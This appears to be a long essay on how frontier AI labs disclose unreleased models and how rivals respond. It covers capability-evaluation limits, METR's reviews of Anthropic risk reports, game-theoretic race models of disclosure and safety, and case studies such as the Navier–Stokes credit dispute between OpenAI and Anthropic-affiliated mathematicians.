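The August release raises the same question. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That is not necessarily how much the lab spent looking for them.

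OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October proofs. For the other 362 results, readers can't tell how much people helped, because the prompt might have contained only the problem or also the key idea for solving it.

Mathematicians had raised the wider problem of closed models before the release. An advisory group that OpenAI helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary systems. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics.

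Labs can avoid some of these problems without opening up their models. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by outside experts, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI did not choose the problems, and everyone knew how many there were. But ten problems give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. If a model solved five, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

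### How accurate results can understate a model

Labs may exaggerate what their models can do, but they also have reasons to underestimate it, because a model that crosses a danger threshold commits the lab to more security and testing. A lab can underestimate a model without being dishonest, by not testing it thoroughly.

To get the best performance out of a model, researchers try different prompts, give it better tools and let it run for longer, a process they call elicitation. Better tools alone more than doubled the speed-up that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on Anthropic's low-level coding task. A lab that had tried only the standard tools would have reported an accurate result but missed more than half of the improvement. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it didn't with that particular set-up, so claims that a model is *not* capable of something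 need much more evidence than claims that it is.

Tests that have become too easy cause a different kind of understatement. If a test has 100 tasks and four have faulty marking, a model that can do all the valid tasks scores 96, and so does any better model released later. A lab could publish a score of 96 for three generations in a row, and progress would seem to have stopped.

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research by itself were saturated, so the company turned to its staff.

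### A safety judgment based on 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence for what the model could do came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey in detail, using the survey questions and other material that Anthropic shared privately.

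The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it, the survey would not have ruled out a risk that most people would find alarming.

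Five of the 16 participants did not tick that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate summary was that fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

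Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers tends to bias the result in one direction, even if everyone is honest. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the survey's framing may also have biased the answers. Employees read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs into a decision about safety levels, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

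METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. Self-reports can therefore err in either direction, and a lab can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully replace a researcher. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

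METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. This is a serious problem for unreleased models, which have no record of public use. Anthropic surveyed its staff again about Mythos Preview, which it never released to the general public.

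### What outside access adds

Outside reviewers get very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had relatively little access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find bad reasoning in it, but they are unlikely to find evidence the company omitted.

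METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published in November, was much more thorough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and its unreleased models. Its central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

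The access was still valuable. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. Anthropic's own warning threshold is also roughly a factor of two.

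METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further and judged from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that AI caused the speed-up, so the public evidence is thin.

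Outsiders who relied on public models would have struggled to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the public data fit a single jump at Mythos with steady progress before and after, but that this pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included.

### One report on four labs

The broadest disclosure about unreleased models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that labs use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was.

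METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR combined the results into one public report. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The assessment covered whatever models each company had at the time, released or not, so it could include models that the public might never see.

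The public learned from this that the labs' agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided success was easy to verify, and that they were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgment. These conclusions are more trustworthy than if a lab had made them, because METR ran its own tests and had no product to sell.

METR acknowledges that any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. This weakens the unravelling argument, which depends on outsiders noticing who has stayed silent. For example, METR's home page lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. Amazon may have taken part in a separate pilot or left this one, and readers can't tell which because companies could leave silently.

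Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't very relevant and that it couldn't solidly defend. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore learn roughly what the best internal models could do in early 2026, but not which lab had the best one or how far ahead it was.

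METR probably had to accept these terms to get four competitors to take part. It depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses, and acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and its smaller decisions. The arrangement works less well if a company has something bad to hide, because it then has the strongest reason to leave.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its *Updates* list of publications contained no second report as of 23 November, and its home page showed none on 5 December. Its newer assessments of internal models and monitoring each cover a single company. The only joint assessment of four labs' internal models therefore dates from a period that ended on 16 March. If time horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since then, the best models can now handle tasks about five times as long as the best models METR examined could.

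## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race safer or more dangerous?

If METR published a reliable monthly ranking of the labs' best internal models, a lab that turned out to be far ahead might decide it had time for more testing, while a lab just behind might cut its testing short. People who expect the second response often cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which concludes that AI races become more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper's equations support that conclusion for teams that start out knowing nothing. But labs already know roughly how good their own models are, and for them the same equations often show that learning about rivals' capabilities makes the race safer.

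### A race where caution costs speed

The paper models the race as a formal game in which teams can give up safety for a better chance of finishing first. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.

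The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while the largest possible advantage from skill is m. When m is well below 1, a weak team can beat a strong one by being reckless.

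Take two teams, neither of which knows anybody's capability, including its own. Both choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth es more than losing, since a winner expects s and a loser expects (1 − e)s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the risk of disaster. Cutting stops paying when es/m = 1/2, so each team settles at

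s = m/(2e).

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut their safety to make up for being weak. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(1 + e), which pushes the teams' scores closer together. With m = e = 0.6, scores fall within a range of 0.225, compared with 0.6 when nobody knows anything. In such a tight field, a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins, so strong teams cut theirs too. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2m/3, and the winner's average safety is therefore

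2m/(3(1 + e)).

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Call it g. To win, the follower has to be less safe than the leader by at least g, so the most it can get by winning is s − g. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gives up if the leader's safety is no higher than g/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level. The average gap between two teams is m/3, which makes the winner's average safety

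m/(3e).

All three formulas hold when m is no larger than e. When both are 0.6, the risk of disaster is 50% if teams don't know even their own capability, 75% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if each team knows every team's.

### Starting from what labs already know

Teams in this model are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own, and that is the result people remember. But a lab that tests its own models can't go back to not knowing how good they are. If all the labs disclosed their capability levels, they would move from the second case, private information, to the third, public information, and the risk would fall from 75% to 67%. Whenever m is no larger than e, the same step lowers the average risk for any number of teams and any enmity below 1. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that public information can be safer than private information, but left this exception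 out of their conclusion.

The average combines races that disclosure makes safer with races it makes more dangerous. With m and e still at 0.6, a leader with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.375 without disclosure, which means a 62.5% risk of disaster. If disclosure shows that its rival is at 0.1, the rival gives up, the leader can be more careful, and the risk falls to 17%. If disclosure shows that the rival is at 0.55, the risk rises to 92%. Disclosure lowers the risk whenever the rival has less than five-eighths of the leader's capability, which happens in five-eighths of races. A lab considering disclosure may not know whether its race is one of these.

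The 67% figure also depends on which equilibrium is chosen. Only the winner's safety matters, so a follower that expects to lose could drop all its precautions without making itself worse off. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to g, the size of its lead, to stay in front. If the leader wins ties, this is also an equilibrium, and its average risk is 80%, which would make disclosure more dangerous than secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues chose the safest equilibrium without much discussion, but later work supports their choice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. A follower that drops its precautions then risks winning and causing a disaster. The game then has only one equilibrium, and as the role of luck shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches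 the one Armstrong and colleagues chose.

Disclosure does become more dangerous than secrecy when skill matters enough. The table gives the risk of disaster for an enmity of 0.6.

| Teams | m | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
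| 2 | 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 26% | 39% |

With two teams, disclosure lowers the risk until m reaches about 1.62 and raises it after that. With five teams, the switch comes at about 2. This happens because when teams know only their own capability, only weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as m grows. When teams also know each other's capability, even a very strong leader takes risks if its nearest rival is close behind, and close finishes remain fairly common.

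Nobody has measured m or e for AI labs, but there is some reason to think m is small. GPT-4's seven-month wait for release was longer than the average lead that the best closed models now have over open-weight ones. Not all of that wait was for safety, but a lab that skipped its precautions could plausibly overtake a rival. If m is small, disclosure helps only slightly in this model. At m = 0.1, it lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, and the race is extremely dangerous with or without disclosure.

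The model also leaves out some risks of disclosure. It has fixed capabilities, so rivals can't use what a disclosure reveals to build better AI. The prize is fixed too, but in practice a disclosure could change how large rivals think it is. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. An impressive disclosure could convince rivals that the market is above that size, and so lead them to race.

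### How much luck there is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, which exaggerates how much a small cut in safety can achieve. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which describes two states racing for a dangerous military technology, a team whose score is higher by L wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−dL)).

The decisiveness of the race, d, determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At d = 0, the winner is random. At d = 6, the leader wins about 65% of the time with a lead of 0.1 and about 95% with a lead of 0.5.

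In the main example, where m is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. This is because two rivals who can see that they are level will cut their precautions drastically if a tiny advantage settles the race, but gain little by cutting them if luck plays a large part. The extra danger from public information isn't always large. If there is no luck at all, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49.5% whether information is public or private.

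It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into progress. That describes recent AI models fairly well, since some of their abilities have followed steady trends for years. But decisiveness in the paper's game-theoretic model also means that one side takes the whole prize. A lab with the second-best AI model still has customers, and it can take the lead a few months later. This makes a small lead less valuable and weakens the case for secrecy.

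Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. This matters for AI because several labs run powerful models at once. The race is then more dangerous in all three information cases. Suppose that both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.6, and nobody knows anybody's capability. Each team chooses a safety level 30% lower than it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, because part of the risk it creates falls on its rival's project, which it cares about less.

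### When a lead discourages a rival

Economists studied how firms respond to a rival's lead long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied patent races in which a firm needs several breakthroughs to win. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) models a version with two firms and two breakthroughs. Each firm chooses how hard to work. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely, but the cost rises with the square of the effort.

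If the firms in the model can see each other's progress and don't discount the future, the first breakthrough by either one leads the other to cut its effort by 30%, since it now has a smaller chance of winning. If the firm that is behind then makes its own first breakthrough, the leader works 76% harder. The two firms together work about twice as hard when they are level and one step from the patent as when one is a step ahead. Learning a rival's position therefore discourages a firm that is behind and spurs one that is level.

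Kocourek then lets firms hide their progress and asks when one would choose to reveal a breakthrough. Revealing it may persuade the rival to slow down, but a rival that has already made the breakthrough, or makes it later, will work harder because it knows the race is close. That rival will also keep its own success secret from then on, leaving the firm that disclosed with less information. When breakthroughs are hard to make, the rival is probably still behind, so the firm reveals its success at once. The firm stays silent when they are easy, and at intermediate difficulty each firm would like the other to reveal first.

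In Kocourek's model, firms make higher profits when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory or impossible. The model doesn't include accidents, so this result doesn't address safety. The model also has a finishing line, which AI development may not have. Kocourek notes that Johannes Hörner studied a race without one, in which the leading firm earns money while it stays ahead, and found that competition is not necessarily fiercest when the firms are closest.

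*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a paper on patent races, gives three more reasons to disclose: a firm might want to show that it is strong and committed, drive out rivals that dislike risk, or publish an idea so that nobody else can patent it. The first two depend on discouraging a rival, which seems unlikely to work on a leading AI lab that has already committed enormous sums.

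Even a large lead won't discourage a rival that finds losing intolerable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology until it has caught up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the wider result, a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the follower always gives up if it is far enough behind. If a lab's leaders believe a particular rival's victory would be a catastrophe, showing them that the rival is winning may frighten them into taking more risks.

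### Warnings that reveal progress by accident

A lab can also reveal its lead by publishing a safety warning. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into common software. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders protect themselves. But advanced labs make such findings more often, so a rival can treat the warning as evidence of the lab's progress, even if the lab doesn't disclose that progress directly.

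In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. A rival speeds up its research if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the lab is advanced, so it would always speed up if every lab had to publish its findings. It speeds up less often when warnings are voluntary, because advanced labs have more to lose if it does and are more likely to keep quiet. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced labs publish and 28% of the others do. A published warning then has exactly a 60% chance of coming from an advanced lab, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it sped up more often, fewer advanced labs would publish, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

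Rewarding labs for publishing has mixed effects. When Ding raises the benefit of publishing from 4 to 7, more labs issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one, and the warnings go from slightly reducing the risk of an accident to slightly increasing it. Letting labs also report in confidence to the people who can fix the problem works much better in the example, cutting the share of public warnings that lead the rival to speed up from 61% to 8%.

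If a lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would harm it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even allowing for the rival's response, because otherwise the lab would have kept quiet. But labs also benefit from dramatic warnings in other ways, including publicity, so their warnings may not reduce the risk. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, the same warning would discourage the rival.

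### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

All the models so far are about how a rival responds to a lab's position. But labs that want to slow down together need to know whether the others are really slowing down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, anywhere between a pause and full speed. Safety research advances more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

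Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Both firms would then do better by slowing to the pace of safety research if racing carried a disaster risk above 5% a year. But a firm that slows down alone lets its rival get ahead. Over a range of risk levels, racing together and slowing down together are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing speed alone.

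Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms' internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment. Slowing down together becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the delay were six months, a firm that secretly raced while its rival kept to half speed would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. This is a good argument for disclosure between competitors. The 2013 model leaves it out, because each team in that model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others. The disclosure would need to be regular, since a single score shows how capable a lab's models are but not how fast they are improving.

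Even here, more information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, a firm that stops gives its rival too much time to pull ahead before the rival stops too. Both firms may then race forever, even if both would have stopped had they been able to see each other. But if each firm suspects that the other may never stop, faster news makes it more tempting to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, while much faster news restores it.

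### What people and firms have done in other races

There is little direct evidence on how these effects balance out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that general attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

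They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. If a player had just moved safely and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of the player's next move being unsafe by about 1.8. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind after two safe moves tended to take more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just moved unsafely, the pattern was slightly reversed. The experiment varied only the size of the risk, so it can't show how people would have played without knowing their opponent's position.

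Drug companies provide better evidence about real firms, though it concerns rivals' failures. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined drug projects between 1997 and 2014, focusing on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. A rival's failure gives a company a reason to continue, because it has one less competitor, but may also be a reason to stop if it suggests that the company's own drug won't work.

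On average, a rival's failure had a negligible effect on whether companies dropped their own projects, but the effect varied widely. When the failed drug used the same technology, companies became 23% more likely to drop their project. The rate more than doubled if the drug was also for the same disease, and rose by 18% if it was for another disease. When a rival's drug was for the same disease but used a different technology, its failure generally had no effect, although companies with few competitors became less likely to give up. Krieger roughly estimates that learning from rivals' failures redirected more than two billion dollars of research spending.

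Krieger's results suggest that firms respond more to what a rival's result reveals about the technology than to their place in the race. If a lab shows that an approach works, rivals using it should therefore have more reason to continue, even if they also learn that they are behind. The race models leave this out, so they probably understate how likely disclosure is to speed rivals up. The comparison has limits, since drug companies have strong patents and AI labs often can't stop others from copying an idea.

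The same evidence suggests that labs could save each other a lot of wasted effort by disclosing failures, but this doesn't mean a government should force them to. Bobtcheff (2025) argues against mandatory disclosure of negative scientific results when competition is severe, at least if the aim is to avoid unprofitable investments.

### The missile gap

A country can also race hard because it overestimates its rival. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. The 1950s race for long-range missiles is a clearer case, because one side encouraged its rival's overestimate.

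In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could, the opposite of what Khrushchev wanted. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

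Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the Soviet Union wasn't ahead, so it couldn't have proved that it was. A reliable count would have helped by exposing the bluff. A lab's vague boasts about an unreleased model could do similar harm, since rivals can't check them and may assume the worst.

However, proof of a capability doesn't always calm a rival. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and everyone could confirm it was in orbit. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little urgency, but after Sputnik he made it a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. This fits the idea that a small, visible lead spurs a close follower.

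Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and some fit less well. South Africa was never close to matching either superpower, but they present its secret nuclear programme as a race in which secrecy kept the risk low because the gap with the leader was small. In the missile gap case, if fear of falling behind had been the only reason for the American build-up, it should have slowed once the United States learned that it had ten times as many missiles as its rival. Instead, the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

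## What have rivals done when a lab disclosed an unreleased model?

In September 2026, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to work on famous mathematics problems because its staff had heard a false rumour that Anthropic's models had solved one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly confirmed the motive, which makes this the best-documented case of one lab reacting to news of another's unreleased work. In most other cases, the main evidence of a reaction is that two announcements came close together.

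A lab can respond to a rival's disclosure by making a similar one, releasing a model earlier than planned, challenging the claim or restricting access to its own model. It might also do nothing that outsiders can see. The table lists the main disclosures since December 2024, each with a later move by a rival that could be a response.

| Disclosure | Rival's move | Gap | Kind of move | Evidence of a link |
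|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2024: OpenAI previews o3 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 31 days | No clear response | Weak: DeepSeek had previewed R1 before o3 |
| 19 July 2025: OpenAI announces Olympiad gold | Google DeepMind announces the same score | 2 days | Matching and challenge | Weak: both attempted the same exam |
| 7 April 2026: Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI limits Astra's hacking abilities | Months | Restricted access | Weak: OpenAI had its own safety reasons |
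| Late July 2026: Anthropic reports weaknesses in cryptography | OpenAI publishes ten proofs | Days | Matching | Weak: the proofs took time to prepare |
| 1 Sept 2026: rumour about Anthropic | OpenAI tries the same kind of problem | Same day | Matching | Strong: OpenAI confirms it |
| 8 Sept 2026: OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | An Anthropic mathematician and a colleague announce a stronger result | 73 days | Matching | Moderate: they already worked on related problems |
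| 6 Oct 2026: OpenAI's mass release of proofs | Riemann proof by the same mathematician and Claude | 45 days | Building on the disclosure | Moderate: his timeline starts with an OpenAI result |
| 20 Nov 2026: the Riemann proof | OpenAI settles the matrix multiplication exponent | 4 days | Matching | Weak: it completes work from October |
| 23 Nov 2026: Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof | OpenAI publishes its own proof | Same day | Probably early release | Moderate, for the date only |
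| 24 Nov 2026: OpenAI's new results | Anthropic's invariant subspace paper | 8 days | Matching | Weak: a different problem |

### A preview and an exam

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Reasoning Model in Race With Google*, the company showed that o3 outperformed its predecessor, o1, and invited safety researchers to apply to test it. It planned to release a smaller version at the end of January and the full model shortly after. The full model came out in mid-April, so rivals had almost four months' notice.

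The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a month after OpenAI previewed o3. DeepSeek was catching up with o1, which OpenAI had introduced in September, rather than replying to the preview. It had already let people try an early version of R1 in November, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o3. OpenAI's schedule also explains the date of the preview, which came on the last of 12 days of product livestreams the company had arranged for December.

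The next case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top competition for school students, in July 2025. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level, and later gave its score as 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. It could not have built a gold-medal model in the two days after OpenAI's announcement. Both labs had attempted that year's problems and had a reason to publish as soon as the competition ended.

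However, a Google DeepMind researcher publicly challenged OpenAI's claim to a medal, arguing that any such claim required using the official marking guidelines. The competition's coordinators had marked Google DeepMind's answers, whereas OpenAI had hired former medallists to mark its model's work. OpenAI's early announcement therefore let a rival question how far outsiders could trust the score. The timing also annoyed people, since the organisers had asked labs not to distract from the students' achievements.

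### After Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 should have been a good test of how rivals respond, because the system card contained detailed results and the company wasn't selling the model to the general public. A rival could have hurried out its best model to avoid falling behind and to win the customers Anthropic was turning away, or it could have taken the warning seriously and restricted its model instead.

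It is hard to show that OpenAI did either. It released GPT-5.5 the same spring, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. But OpenAI had already been releasing new models every few months. Showing that GPT-5.5 came out early would require knowing when OpenAI had originally planned to launch it.

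OpenAI's later decision to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers looks more like Anthropic's approach. Anthropic may have made such a restriction easier by going first, since customers had already seen a leading lab do it. But OpenAI had also judged that Astra reached the "critical" level on OpenAI's own scale for cybersecurity, and two labs with similarly dangerous models could easily choose similar precautions independently.

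Mythos Preview affected what Anthropic told investors and customers. Around the end of May, Fortune reported in one headline that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with a $965 billion valuation and expected to release a Mythos model soon. Restricting a model and then promising a version of it is a form of preannouncement, whatever the reason for the restriction.

In another exchange, at the end of July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography, using $100,000 worth of tokens. A few days later, OpenAI published its ten mathematical proofs from an unreleased version of Astra. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described this as "OpenAI's turn to flex". The two companies may well have been competing for attention, but OpenAI can't have done all the work in the few days after Anthropic's announcement, which at most affected when OpenAI published. According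 to the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, people worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a place where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

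OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it solved the problem. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and the model was already doing unusually well at mathematics. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set the model to work on all the Millennium problems still open, along with a few other problems.

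One of the others was an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 copies of the model worked together as agents for about 50 hours and found that such a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best chance, moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal version of the proof.

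The rumour had come from the work of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had shown that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it (the forced version of the problem), but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only on 6 September, when it contacted them to suggest publishing at the same time.

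The talks went badly. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results first, in what Willison calls a hastily published version, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later. The rumour therefore led OpenAI to start a project it might otherwise have left until later, and led the two mathematicians to publish before they had finished explaining their work.

Buckmaster then asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising line of research from the pair's unpublished work. He also suggested that drafts they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have played a part (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI denies both. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched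 user data, as TNW reports. But OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

Buckmaster also says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said in private that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. According to his account in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would risk his career. Bubeck has apologised for the remark, which Buckmaster took as a threat.

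Some of the technical evidence favours OpenAI. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI says it assigned some groups of agents to versions that would prove fluids always stay smooth and others to versions that would disprove it. The successful proof uses an outside force, as the pair's Euler work did, but agents told to try every version could have found that approach without a hint. OpenAI's Euler result also covers a different case from the pair's, and Altman said after seeing their work that the two approaches seemed different.

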